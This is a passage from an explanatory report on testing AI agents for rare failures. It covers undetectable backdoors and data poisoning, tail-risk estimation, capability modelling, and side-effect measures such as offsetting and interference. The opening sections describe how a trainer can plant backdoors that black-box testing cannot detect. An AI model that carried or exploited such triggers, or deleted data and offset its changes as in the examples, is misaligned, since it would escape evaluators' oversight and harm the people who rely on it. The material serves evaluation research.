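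Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, a malicious trainer can plant such a backdoor whatever the training procedure, and black-box testing won't detect it. No efficient algorithm that can only query the backdoored program can tell it apart from an honestly trained one. The backdoor is also non-replicable, meaning that seeing many altered applications doesn't help someone without the key alter a new one to trigger it.

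This theorem covers evaluators who choose their queries adaptively, and it doesn't need a trapdoor. It assumes a malicious trainer and someone with the key who sends in altered inputs. It applies to programs that sort inputs into two classes. An agent does much more than that, although some of its decisions, such as whether to delete a file, are also choices between two options.

Since the bank can't detect the backdoor, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest neutralising it by adding random noise to each application several times and averaging the decisions. This works only if the noise is larger than the changes the key-holder makes, and a key-holder who knows how much noise the bank adds can make larger changes.

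Many attackers have less control than this. They can add examples to the training data but can't alter the training itself. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers attacks in which the rule for recognising triggers enters training only through the labels on examples. If training installs the rule, then training is a way to learn the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with the same number of examples can repeat it. So an attacker can't install a rule this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn.

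Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Attackers could install a rule that depended on a single secret position in the input, and defenders could reconstruct it. Neither group did better than chance when the rule was as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem.

The defender in this argument has full access to the model and, more importantly, already has labelled examples of triggers. A company might have such examples after an incident, but an evaluator testing an unfamiliar agent has none, and Kaneko's result doesn't make the first trigger easier to find.

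### Ordinary failures leave clues

The obvious reply to these theorems is that real failures have causes. They are not hidden at random, and usually nobody has hidden them on purpose. The same cause tends to produce similar failures in similar situations, so if the disk agent deletes a backup because the temporary files were hard to find, it will probably do the same on other servers with deeply nested folders.

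A failure can also have a small, measurable probability long before anyone sees it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five open models without trying to bypass their safety training. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always picked its most likely token, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 18%.

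A searcher can use these small probabilities like the clicks of the combination lock, to judge whether he is getting closer. Angell and colleagues also had another language model reword each request 25 times without trying to make it more effective. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but for one rewording it was 19%.

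Adversarial search exploits this kind of structure. The evaluator tries some inputs, keeps the ones that come closest to causing a failure, varies them and repeats. Finding one failure proves that the agent can fail, but it doesn't show how often it will. If the search finds that the disk agent deletes the backup on a server with 10,000 nested folders, the evaluator still doesn't know how many customers have such a server. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that searches can find failures too rare to matter, and can miss important ones by varying the wrong part of the input or getting stuck.

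A more modest approach is to rerun some of the existing tests. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studies how to choose which tests to repeat, using the results of a brief first round and similarities between the prompts.

An evaluator can search for rare behaviour and keep track of its probability at the same time. Suppose one prompt in ten makes a model write more than 1,000 words, one in ten of those makes it write more than 2,000, and one in ten of those more than 4,000. Then one prompt in a thousand produces more than 4,000 words, and the evaluator never had to estimate a proportion smaller than one in ten.

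Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, turn this into a method called *RareTrap*:

1. Draw random prompts and keep a fixed fraction of them, those with the most extreme responses.
2. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response back below the threshold, until there is a full new set.
3. Repeat with a higher threshold until the responses reach the level of interest, then multiply the fractions.

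The method requires only prompts and responses. Eshra and colleagues applied it to twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and estimated the probability of extremely long answers with as few as 200 queries. But it only works for behaviour that varies by degree. An agent either deletes the only backup or it doesn't, so the evaluator would have to find some measure of how close it came. The prompts also come from a mathematical procedure based on another model's vocabulary, not from users, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the results as estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

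### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes a rare failure common and then corrects for having done so. The evaluator samples from a second version of the agent, called the proposal, that fails more often. Each failure x then counts with the weight

w(x) = p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of x under the original agent and under the proposal. Adding up the weights of the failures and dividing by the number of samples gives an estimate of the original failure rate that is correct on average.

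Suppose the disk agent deletes the backup with probability 0.001 and the proposal does so with probability 0.2. Each deletion has a weight of 0.001/0.2 = 0.005. In 500 runs of the proposal we expect 100 deletions, which gives an estimate of 100 × 0.005/500 = 0.001. The standard error is about 9% of the estimate. The evaluator would need about 125,000 runs of the original agent to get the same precision.

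The method can go badly wrong if the proposal fails in different ways from the original. Suppose that half of the original agent's deletions come from a typed command and half from a script. If the proposal types the command in 20% of runs but uses the script only once in 100,000 runs, 500 runs will almost certainly include no script deletions, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In about one in 200 such evaluations, a script deletion will appear with a weight of 50 and push the estimate to around 0.1, a hundred times the true rate. The errors cancel on average over many evaluations, but each individual estimate is inaccurate.

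Angell and colleagues built their proposals by adding a vector to a model's internal activations that made it less likely to refuse. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to measure probabilities of around one in 10,000. However, this method requires access to the weights. An evaluator who can only run the agent can change its prompt to make failures more common, but cannot correct for the change without the probabilities p(x) and q(x).

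Reichherzer and colleagues work with two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after. In their main example, they trained Qwen3-8B to write code that always takes the same time to compare secret codes, because the running time of an ordinary comparison can leak information about the secret. A run counts as a failure if the model writes an ordinary comparison instead. Two thousand runs of either version typically contained no failures, so direct testing on that scale couldn't show whether the training had helped.

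Their method, *ALE*, measures how the training changed the probability of each token and then applies that change in reverse, with adjustable strength α. The trained model is at α = −1, the untrained one at α = 0, and larger values exaggerate the bad behaviour. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. The token probabilities of those failures also show how fast the failure rate P changes with α. If s is the slope of log P at that point, the estimate for the trained model is

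P(−1) ≈ P(4.5) × e^(−5.5s).

The estimate is sensitive to small errors in the slope s. It would be about 3 in 100,000 if s were 1.5 and about 1 in 100,000 if s were 1.7.

Even so, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates that Reichherzer and colleagues measured directly. *ALE* could estimate rates down to about one in 100,000 from around a thousand labelled runs, where direct testing could need hundreds of thousands. Importance sampling, which reweights the same failures, was more accurate on short pieces of code, which could fail in only one way. On longer functions, which could fail in several ways, its estimates were sometimes far off, and extrapolating along the slope was safer. However, log P is not guaranteed to follow a straight line. The method also needs the token probabilities of both versions and an automatic check for a failure defined in advance.

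### Extrapolating from the worst cases

Importance sampling estimates how often one prompt leads to a failure. A deployed model receives a huge number of different prompts, and some of the most dangerous may not be in the test set. Jones and colleagues try to forecast how dangerous those missing prompts will be.

They start from each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. They convert it into a score

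ψ = −log(−log p)

and sort the queries by score. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives some reason to expect a simple pattern among the highest scores. If S(ψ) is the fraction of queries that score above ψ, then

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for some constants a and b. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it. The riskiest query among n should be near the point where S(ψ) = 1/n.

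In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that the riskiest query in a hundred has p = 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds, so the forecast continues:

| Queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% |
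| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

An evaluator who tried each of the first thousand queries once would almost certainly see no failures, but could still infer from the pattern that the millionth query might cause one.

Risk can also build up across many queries, even if each one is unlikely to cause a failure. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one failure is about 63%. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk and forecast it separately.

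For their main experiments, they generated 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

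The average error, however, was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If this average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts of aggregate risk from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 20. Developers can use these methods to learn that a problem is likely to appear at scale, but the estimates of its size are very rough.

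In most of these experiments, the elicitation probability was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which the researchers could calculate from the model's token probabilities. A black-box evaluator would have to sample many answers to each query. Jones and colleagues tried this with 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku, counting the answers that contained a telltale keyword. They correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half in 75% of their forecasts.

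Angell and colleagues followed this up in 2026, using importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful answer rather than of a specific sentence. They randomly split 7,725 rewordings of 309 requests and used 30% of them to accurately predict the worst risks among the other 70%. The split made this test easier, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and rewordings of the same request could fall into both.

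### When extrapolation fails

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. They suggest collecting test queries from past use or a small trial release. But a sample collected earlier misses the new uses people find as they discover what a model can do, and the new queries attackers try when the old ones stop working.

The test set may also be too small to reach the tail. The ten highest scores out of 100 are the top tenth, and the pattern may differ in the top thousandth. Even with a larger test set, a line based on only ten points could change noticeably with another sample of queries.

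Extrapolation cannot predict failures from a separate mechanism that never appears in the sample. In the table's example, suppose one query in 100,000 also contained a secret phrase that always causes a failure. A test set of 1,000 queries would have a 1% chance of containing the phrase. Without it, the ten highest scores would be the same as before, and the forecast for 100,000 queries would still be 1.7%. But there would be a 63% chance that at least one of those 100,000 queries contained the phrase, and that query's elicitation probability would be 100%.

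Extending these methods to agents would take a lot of computation. Jones et al. and Angell et al. used single questions and answers in their experiments. For the disk agent, each query would be a server together with a notes file, and each sample would be a complete clean-up. Measuring elicitation probabilities for 1,000 servers with 100 runs each would take 100,000 runs, and the estimate would still usually be zero for a server on which the agent deletes the backup once in a thousand runs.

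## Building a model of what an agent can do from queries

Even with an accurate failure rate for every server, an evaluator would not know which feature of a server makes the disk agent delete the backup. Siddharth Srivastava's group at Arizona State University develops methods that look for such features by querying an agent and building a readable model of its capabilities. The model lists the conditions each capability requires, its possible effects and the probability of each effect.

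A café robot from Verma, Karia and Srivastava (2023), in *Autonomous Capability Assessment of Sequential Decision-Making Systems in Stochastic Settings*, shows what such a model looks like. The robot can pick up an item only if its arm is empty, its battery has charge, and both the robot and the item are at the chosen location. One of three things then happens:

| Probability | Effect |
|---|---|
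| 0.7 | The robot holds the item, which is no longer at the location |
| 0.2 | The battery runs flat |
| 0.1 | Nothing changes |

The model is written in predicates, which are statements that are true or false at any given moment. The café robot's model has five: whether the robot is at a given location, whether an item is at a given location, whether the arm is empty, whether the battery has charge, and whether the robot is holding a given item. The evaluator supplies the predicates and a program that checks whether each one is true.

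### Deterministic agents

The group began with agents whose commands always have the same effect in the same state. Verma, Marpally and Srivastava (2019), in *Asking the Right Questions*, point out that even these agents have many possible models. A command can require a predicate to be true, require it to be false, or ignore it. It can also make the predicate true, make it false, or leave it alone. Two of these nine combinations are redundant, because making a predicate true changes nothing if the command already requires it to be true, and likewise for false. That leaves seven combinations for each pair of command and predicate, so two commands and five predicates allow 7¹⁰ possible models, or about 280 million.

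Their algorithm determines how one predicate appears in the conditions or the effects of one command, then moves to the next question, so it doesn't have to test these models one by one. With two commands, conditions and effects for each, and five predicates, there are only 2 × 2 × 5 = 20 such questions, each with three possible answers.

A query consists of a starting state and a plan. The response is the number of steps the agent completed and the state in which it stopped. For example, the evaluator can tell a delivery agent to load the same package into a truck twice. The agent loads it once and then stops, because the package is no longer at the depot. This rules out every model in which loading a package leaves it where it was.

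Verma and colleagues prove that their algorithm always finishes and that every model it returns behaves exactly like the agent. The algorithm took 17 queries to model a gripper robot with three commands and five predicates, and 535 for the card game FreeCell, with ten commands and 100 predicates. L* needed a teacher to confirm its final model, because an unknown machine might always have more states. In Verma and colleagues' setting, the predicates fix the possible states in advance, so the algorithm can stop when it has settled every question.

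### From keystrokes to capabilities

A list of commands can be a poor description of what an agent can do. The main example in *Discovering User-Interpretable Capabilities of Black-Box Planning Agents* (Verma, Marpally and Srivastava, 2021) is a game based on *The Legend of Zelda*, where the commands are keystrokes. A user would rather know whether the agent can defeat the monster, which depends on how well the agent chooses a series of keystrokes.

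The algorithm records the agent playing and translates the recording into the user's predicates. Each change in those predicates becomes a candidate capability. For instance, when the monster goes from alive to not alive, the algorithm adds "defeat the monster" as a candidate. To find out when the agent can do this, the algorithm describes two situations and tells the agent to get from one to the other.

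This works if the agent can move freely between any two detailed game states that the user's predicates don't distinguish. If the predicates identify which room the player is in, but a wall divides that room, the agent may be able to reach the monster from only one half, and the model cannot express the difference between the halves.

Verma and colleagues tested two kinds of agent on four games. Agents that followed a fixed policy nearly always needed more queries than agents that searched for a route, because many of the requested situations were outside the policy's usual path. When a fixed-policy agent fails such a request, an evaluator learns that its policy doesn't lead to the requested situation, but another policy with the same keystrokes might.

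### Why watching can give the wrong model

Many earlier methods learned their models from recordings of whatever the agent happened to do. Verma and Srivastava (2021), in *Learning Causal Models of Autonomous Agents using Interventions*, give the example of a delivery robot that has only encountered blue crates. A program that looks for what all the successful deliveries have in common may conclude that the robot can deliver only blue crates. A single test with a red crate would correct this error, while more recordings of blue crates would not.

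Recordings can mislead even if they include crates of both colours. Suppose the robot can't lift heavy crates, and the warehouse paints its heavy crates red. The recordings will show the robot delivering blue crates and failing to deliver red ones, which fits "the crate must be blue" just as well as "the crate must be light". To tell which is right, the evaluator has to test the robot on a crate that doesn't follow the warehouse's colour scheme, such as a light crate painted red.

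An intervention changes one thing deliberately instead of waiting for it to vary. Verma and Srivastava use two kinds. Choosing the starting state shows which conditions a command requires, and choosing the commands shows what effects they have. However, an evaluator can only separate properties that they have predicates for. If the red crates in the warehouse are all heavy, an evaluator with no predicate for weight who tests one will see the robot fail to lift it, and the test will seem to confirm that crates have to be blue.

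Watching an agent is also a poor way to notice that it has lost an ability. *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents* (Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava, 2022) describes a rover that could collect rock samples whenever its battery was at least half full, but needs a full battery after a software update. If the updated rover no longer tries to collect samples at half charge, a recording of its work will show fewer samples but no failed attempts.

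An evaluator can find the change by putting the rover at half charge and telling it to collect a sample. If the rover always takes the shortest route to its goal, the evaluator can also infer that it has probably lost an ability whenever it recharges before collecting a sample that, under the old model, it could have collected at once. This inference would be risky for an agent built on a language model, which may take detours for no good reason.

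Nayyar and colleagues start from the old model and a few recordings of the changed agent, and concentrate their queries on the parts that seem to have changed. The amount of re-testing is therefore proportional to the size of the change. Like the earlier methods, theirs assumes a deterministic agent. If the café robot failed even once to pick up a can, these methods would reject the correct model.

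### How QACE works

QACE, short for Query-based Autonomous Capability Estimation, is the 2023 method that Verma, Karia and Srivastava developed for agents like the café robot. It first works out which effects are possible, and only then how probable they are:

1. Take the evaluator's list of predicates and the names of the agent's commands, and start with a model in which every command has no conditions and no effects.
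2. Pick a predicate and a location, meaning either the conditions or the effects of one command. Make three candidate models that are identical except at this point. In one the predicate appears as true, in another as false, and in the third it doesn't appear.
3. Take two of the candidates and find a query for which they predict different results.
4. Put the query to the agent several times and record every transition, that is, the state before each command, the command, and the state after it.
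5. Discard any candidate whose predictions conflict with the results. Repeat with the remaining pair, then go on to the next predicate and location.
6. When every point is settled, estimate the probability of each effect from the recorded transitions.

Most of the difficulty is in the third step, because there are too many possible queries to try them all. QACE turns the problem into one that existing planning software can solve. The planner applies the same commands to two imaginary copies of the café, each of which follows one of the candidates. It looks for a sequence of commands after which the copies differ, or after which some command is possible in only one of them.

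Because commands can have several outcomes, the planner produces a policy instead of a fixed list of commands. Under one policy in the paper, the robot picks up an item if there is one on the table and its arm is empty, carries it to the dishwasher, and puts it in. Along with the policy, the query specifies a starting state, a stopping condition, a maximum number of steps, and the number of attempts, η.

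Suppose QACE has to find out how the battery affects the pick-up command. The candidates are "the battery must have charge", "the battery must be flat" and "the battery doesn't matter". The first query puts a robot with a charged battery beside a can. The robot can carry out the command, which rules out "the battery must be flat". The second query is the same except that the battery is flat. The robot can't carry out the command, which also rules out "the battery doesn't matter" and leaves only "the battery must have charge".

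The response has to show whether the robot was able to carry out the command. If the evaluator saw only the state of the café afterwards, a robot that couldn't act would look the same as one that had acted but got the 10% outcome in which nothing changes. Repeating the query would also solve this, since a working robot would have only a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting that outcome five times in a row.

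### How many runs the probabilities need

To estimate a probability, QACE divides the number of times an effect occurred by the number of times the robot carried out the command. To get the 0.2 for a flat battery to within 0.05, with 95% confidence, we need

n = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246,

or about 250 runs.

According to Verma and colleagues, each command appears in at least 2 × |P| queries, where |P| is the number of predicates. Their experiments ran each query η = 5 times, so the café robot's pick-up command, with five predicates, would get at least 2 × 5 × 5 = 50 attempts. With 50 attempts, the margin of error is about 0.11 either way, so an evaluator could not tell a robot that runs flat in 10% of attempts from one that does in 30%. Raising η to 25 would provide the 250 runs.

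### Soundness and completeness

A model is sound if the agent can produce every transition the model allows. It is complete if it allows every transition the agent can produce. A model of the café robot that leaves out the flat battery is sound but incomplete. One that includes all three real effects and a false one, the robot sometimes dropping the can, is complete but unsound.

QACE learns a model before it estimates probabilities. Verma and colleagues prove that this model is sound if its predicates are among those needed to describe the agent's true behaviour, and also complete if it has all of those predicates. They also prove that the estimated probabilities converge to the true ones as η grows, provided there is some state from which all of a command's effects can be told apart. For example, if a command sometimes switches on a light, the evaluator has to try it at least once with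 the light off.

The completeness proof seems to assume that every possible effect appears during the queries. This is a safe assumption for the flat battery, because the chance of missing it in 50 attempts is about one in 70,000. But if an effect has a 1% chance of occurring on each attempt, 50 attempts would miss it about 60% of the time. The resulting model would list the command's other effects with no sign that one was missing.

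In the experiments, QACE modelled five simulated agents: the café robot, a warehouse robot, a driver, an emergency responder and an elevator controller. It learned from a single problem with at most seven objects. Verma and colleagues then tested the models on problems with twice as many objects. They measured accuracy by variational distance, the average difference between the true and predicted probabilities of a transition. The distance was close to zero for all five agents.

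QACE was compared with GLIB, a method that picks distant goals and learns from the attempts to reach them. GLIB was not compatible with the café robot's software, so the comparison covered the other four agents, with 30 runs per method and a four-hour limit. QACE was much faster on three of them and slightly worse on the warehouse robot. QACE needed at most 4% as many samples as the better-performing version of GLIB to reach the accuracy at which that version levelled off. When GLIB learned something false, it often kept making the same plan and so never encountered evidence of the error.

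These comparisons suit QACE because all four agents come from planning competitions, where the rules are already written as conditions and effects. An agent built on a language model has no such rules for QACE to recover.

### Two models at once

*Discovering and Learning Probabilistic Models of Black-Box AI Capabilities* (Bramblett, Karia and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to such agents. Its method, PCML, doesn't need a list of commands. A capability is an intended result, such as "the agent has the blue key". The evaluator tells the agent to achieve it and records what happens. The model can contain several rules for one capability, so it can represent an agent that usually gets the key from one part of a building but never from another.

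*PCML* maintains two models. The pessimistic model contains only transitions that the agent has produced, while the optimistic model contains every transition that the data do not rule out. If nobody has asked the agent to fetch the key from the south-east corner, only the optimistic model allows for success there. The evaluator needs more data where the two models differ.

The method repeats the following steps:

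1. Collect possible capabilities from the changes seen so far, beginning with a random walk in the simulator.
2. Search for a policy for which the two models predict very different results.
3. Have the agent carry out this policy 25 times from the same starting state.
4. Add the new transitions to the data, add any new capabilities, and rebuild both models.
5. Choose the next starting state from those in which the last runs ended, favouring states that the agent has rarely visited, or go back to the original one.

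It stops when time runs out or when 20 queries in a row produce nothing new.

The program uses Monte Carlo tree search, a technique best known from programs that play board games. Each branch of the tree is a sequence of capabilities. At each point along a branch, the program keeps one probability distribution over states for each model and uses the total variation distance between the two as the score. If the optimistic model gives the agent an 80% chance of having the key by then and the pessimistic model gives it none, the distance is 0.8.

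The program can't explore every branch, so it has to divide its effort between branches that look good and branches it has hardly tried. At state s, it chooses the capability c with the highest value of

Q(s, c) + √2 × √(ln N(s) / N(s, c)).

Q is the estimated value of the capability, N(s) is the number of visits to the state, and N(s, c) is the number of times the program has tried the capability there. Suppose in 1,000 visits the program has tried one capability 990 times, with an estimated value of 0.5, and another ten times, with an estimated value of 0.3. Their scores are 0.62 and 1.48, so the program tries the second one next. The search runs inside the two models, so its 1,000 iterations per query don't require running the agent.

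Bramblett and colleagues built two versions of PCML. *PCML-E* calculates the distributions exactly, which becomes slow when many states are possible. *PCML-S* samples individual states and follows only those possible under both models. A state possible under only one model needs no further planning, because reaching it would already refute the other model.

### What the theorems guarantee

Bramblett and colleagues prove five theorems:

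- **Fit to the data.** The pessimistic model is sound and complete with respect to the recorded transitions, so it contains exactly those. The optimistic model is complete. (The theorem as first posted calls the optimistic model sound, but the proof shows completeness, and a model that allows for unseen transitions can hardly be sound with respect to the seen ones.)
- **Finite data.** If the predicates can express the agent's true behaviour, some finite set of further transitions will make the two models agree.
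- **Agreement means truth.** If the agent has shown all the possible effects of its capabilities, then two models that agree with each other also agree with the agent.
- **Convergence.** With unlimited samples, the variational distance between the learned model and the agent falls to zero.
- **Upper and lower bounds.** Every model that is complete with respect to the data lies between the pessimistic and the optimistic one. When these two coincide, all the others coincide with them.

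An evaluator would most like to rely on the third theorem, because an evaluator can check whether the two models agree. But the theorem requires the data to contain every possible transition, which is a demanding condition. An effect with a probability of 1% has a 78% chance of not appearing in 25 runs, and if it doesn't appear, the two models can agree and both be wrong. The fifth theorem also concludes that the models match the agent. It doesn't state this condition, but its proof begins by assuming it.

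### Results with language-model agents

Three of the tested agents used language models. GPT-4.1-mini moved around a small grid with lava, a key and two locked doors. Llama-3.1-8B chose actions for a simulated robot arm with four blocks and a cup, and Phi-4-multimodal stacked blocks given a picture of them. The other agents included one trained by reinforcement learning to cook in the game *Overcooked* and a conventional planning program called LAO*.

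Nobody has the true model of a language-model agent, so Bramblett and colleagues compared their learned models with about a thousand fresh runs of each agent. Their baseline used the same learning method but replaced the tree search with random sequences of 30 capabilities. Compared with the baseline, *PCML-S* reduced the variational distance by about 60% for the grid agent and 20% for the robot arm, and *PCML-E* reduced it by 60% for the *Overcooked* agent. With the planning program on a blocks task, random exploration needed 19 times as many executions to reach the same accuracy.

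The gains were smallest for the most erratic agents. Phi-4 behaved so randomly that planning a test for it was nearly impossible, and *PCML* led only at the start. The accuracy figures also omit much of what an evaluator would want to know about failures, because Bramblett and colleagues first removed the rules under which a capability never achieved its intended result, along with any capability the agent was never seen to achieve.

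The learned models are more informative than the accuracy figures:

| Agent | Intended result | What the model shows |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Reach the north-west | Succeeds 10% of the time, and also picks up a key and opens a door unnecessarily |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Get the blue key in the south-west | Succeeds 80% of the time from the north-west, but fails when it starts near the key |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Put the green block on the yellow one | Succeeds about 6% of the time, and picks up the whole tower 40% of the time |
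| LAO* | Place block A | Always uses block C if it is clear, and otherwise block B |

An overall success rate for fetching the key would hide that the agent does worse when it starts close by. A developer who knows this can look for the cause. With the robot arm, Bramblett and colleagues found that the object detector often mistook the yellow block for the green one when the two were close together. GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B are small models, and a stronger model might do much better at the same tasks.

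The LAO* result is harder to interpret. The planner could presumably put block A on block B when C is clear, but it never does because of how it breaks ties. A model built from its behaviour therefore covers only what the planner does when told to place the block, which is less than it could do. Bramblett and colleagues say that distinguishing such preferences from real constraints is still an open problem.

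They also tried to generalise from particular objects and places, as QACE does when it learns from a small problem and predicts a larger one. The generalised models were inaccurate. The grid agent could pick up the key from some quarters of the grid but not from others, even when those quarters were connected in the same way. For an agent like this, a rule learned in one place may not hold in another that looks equivalent, so the evaluator has to test each place separately.

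### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the evaluator of the café robot forgets to include a predicate for the battery, and every query starts with a full charge. The pick-up command now seems to have two effects: the robot gets the can 70% of the time, and nothing happens 30% of the time. Both of these can really happen. But the model predicts that three attempts will succeed with probability

1 − 0.3³ ≈ 97%,

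whereas the true figure is

0.7 + 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.1² × 0.7 ≈ 78%,

because a robot with a flat battery can't try again. More queries of the same kind would make the 70% more precise without bringing the prediction any closer to 78%.

An effect can't appear in the model unless there is a predicate for it. Without a predicate for backups, a model of the disk agent would not show the deletions. The number of queries grows only in proportion to the number of predicates, so an evaluator can include many predicates that will probably be irrelevant. GPT-4.1-mini's unnecessary key and door appeared in its model only because somebody had included predicates for keys and doors.

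QACE also assumes full observability, meaning that the evaluator can see everything that affects the result. The disk agent's notes file violates this assumption. If half the tests start from hasty notes, the model will give each clean-up a 15% chance of deleting the backup, regardless of what happened in the previous one. Over ten clean-ups, each with a new backup that could be deleted, it predicts at least one deletion with probability 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%. If the same notes stay in place throughout, the true probability is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰), or about 49%. Adding a predicate for hasty notes would correct the error.

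In a static environment, nothing changes except through the agent's actions. A café is not static while customers are there. If, in 5% of the tests, a customer takes the can just as the robot reaches for it, the model will include a 5% chance that picking up a can makes it vanish. That would be wrong after closing time, when the customers have left. The agent must not change during testing either. If its developer replaces the underlying language model halfway through, the recorded transitions describe a mixture of two agents.

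QACE's simulator must be able to start from chosen states. To test whether the battery matters, the evaluator needs two cafés that differ only in the battery's charge. That is easy in a simulator, but in a real café somebody has to drain the battery and put everything back in its place. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that many users don't have a simulator, and they leave open when it is safe to query an agent in the real world. A simulator can also be wrong. If simulated cans never slip from the robot's grip, the model built from the queries won't include dropped cans.

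*PCML* needs less from the simulator because it begins each query from the original starting state or from one the agent has just reached. It therefore never tests a state that the agent can't reach through its own capabilities. If only a colleague's edit can make the disk agent's notes hasty, *PCML* will model the careful agent and stop after 20 queries with nothing new, even if the evaluator has given it a predicate for hasty notes.

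## Side effects

An evaluator who included a predicate for backups can see that one has disappeared. To call this a side effect of the disk agent, he must also claim that the backup would still exist if the agent had behaved differently. A run shows only what happened, so he has to get the alternative outcome from a control run, a model of the server or an assumption. The result also depends on which alternative behavior he chooses for the comparison.

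### What would have happened otherwise?

Suppose the server automatically deletes the 12 GB backup when it expires at midnight. At 10 p.m. the disk agent, in hasty mode, deletes the backup and 8 GB of temporary files. At 9 a.m. the next day, an evaluator could compare the server with any of three baselines: its starting state, its state if the agent had done nothing, or its state after a competent clean-up.

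| | Temporary files | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| After the hasty run | 12 GB | Gone |
| Starting state | 20 GB | Present |
| Agent did nothing | 20 GB | Gone |
| Competent clean-up | None | Gone |

Compared with the starting state, the company has lost a backup. Compared with doing nothing, it has lost only 8 GB of temporary files, because the backup would have been deleted anyway. Compared with a competent clean-up, the agent has done no lasting damage but has left 12 GB of temporary files behind. The time of the check also matters. At 11 p.m. the backup would count as a loss under all three baselines, and the company would have needed it if the database had failed at 11:30.

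The starting state is the easiest baseline to record, but comparing against it attributes every change during the run to the agent. Even a careful agent would appear to have lost the backup by morning. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) show that penalising an agent for departures from this baseline can lead to what they call interference. In one of their simulations, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer while the agent crosses the room. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes the dish off the belt. A disk agent trained in the same way might cancel the backup's expiry.

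Comparing with inaction removes that incentive but creates another. In a second simulation, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. An intact vase counts as a departure from the inaction baseline, in which the vase breaks, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

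*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) adds that doing nothing is not always safe. If a full disk is about to crash the company's database, an evaluator who uses inaction as the baseline will count the prevented crash as a change caused by the agent. It can also be right for an agent to undo its own changes. For example, an agent that stops a service to clean up should restart it afterwards.

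Using a competent agent's behavior as the baseline avoids some of these problems, because it includes the changes that the task requires. But the evaluator has to decide what a competent agent would have done. A run in careful mode could serve as the baseline for the disk agent. On an open-ended task, two reasonable people might choose different baselines and so disagree about whether a side effect occurred.

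### Relative reachability

Once the evaluator has chosen a baseline, he needs a measure of how far the actual state departs from it. Krakovna and colleagues ask how much harder it has become to reach other states. The reachability of state y from state x is

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps needed to get from x to y, γ is a discount of at most 1, and the maximum is over all policies. With γ = 1, this is the best achievable probability of ever reaching y.

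One could simply measure how hard it is to get back to the baseline state. But once any irreversible change has put that state out of reach, this measure is at its maximum, so deleting a hundred backups would score the same as deleting one. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states. If s is the current state, s′ is the baseline state and there are |S| states in total,

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0).

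For example, a server might have four possible states, depending on whether the backup exists and whether the temporary files exist. Programs keep recreating the temporary files, but nobody can recreate the backup. With γ = 1, deleting the temporary files scores 0, because all four states remain reachable. Deleting the backup scores 0.5, because it makes two of the four unreachable. If nothing recreated the temporary files, deleting them would also score 0.5, because the formula gives every state equal weight, whether or not anyone cares about it.

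To prevent offsetting, Krakovna and colleagues compare the current state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its last action. This is the stepwise inaction baseline. On its own it would miss delayed effects. If the agent schedules a deletion for next week, the backup is still there after the action. They therefore follow both versions forward, with the agent doing nothing, and replace R(s; x) in the formula with a weighted average over future steps:

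(1 − γ) × Σₖ γᵏ R(sₖ; x),

where sₖ is the state after k steps of inaction. The expiring backup now gets a sensible score. If each step is an hour and γ in this average is 0.9, deleting the backup two hours early costs 0.5 × (1 − 0.9²), or about 0.1. Deleting one that would never have expired still costs 0.5.

### Attainable utility preservation

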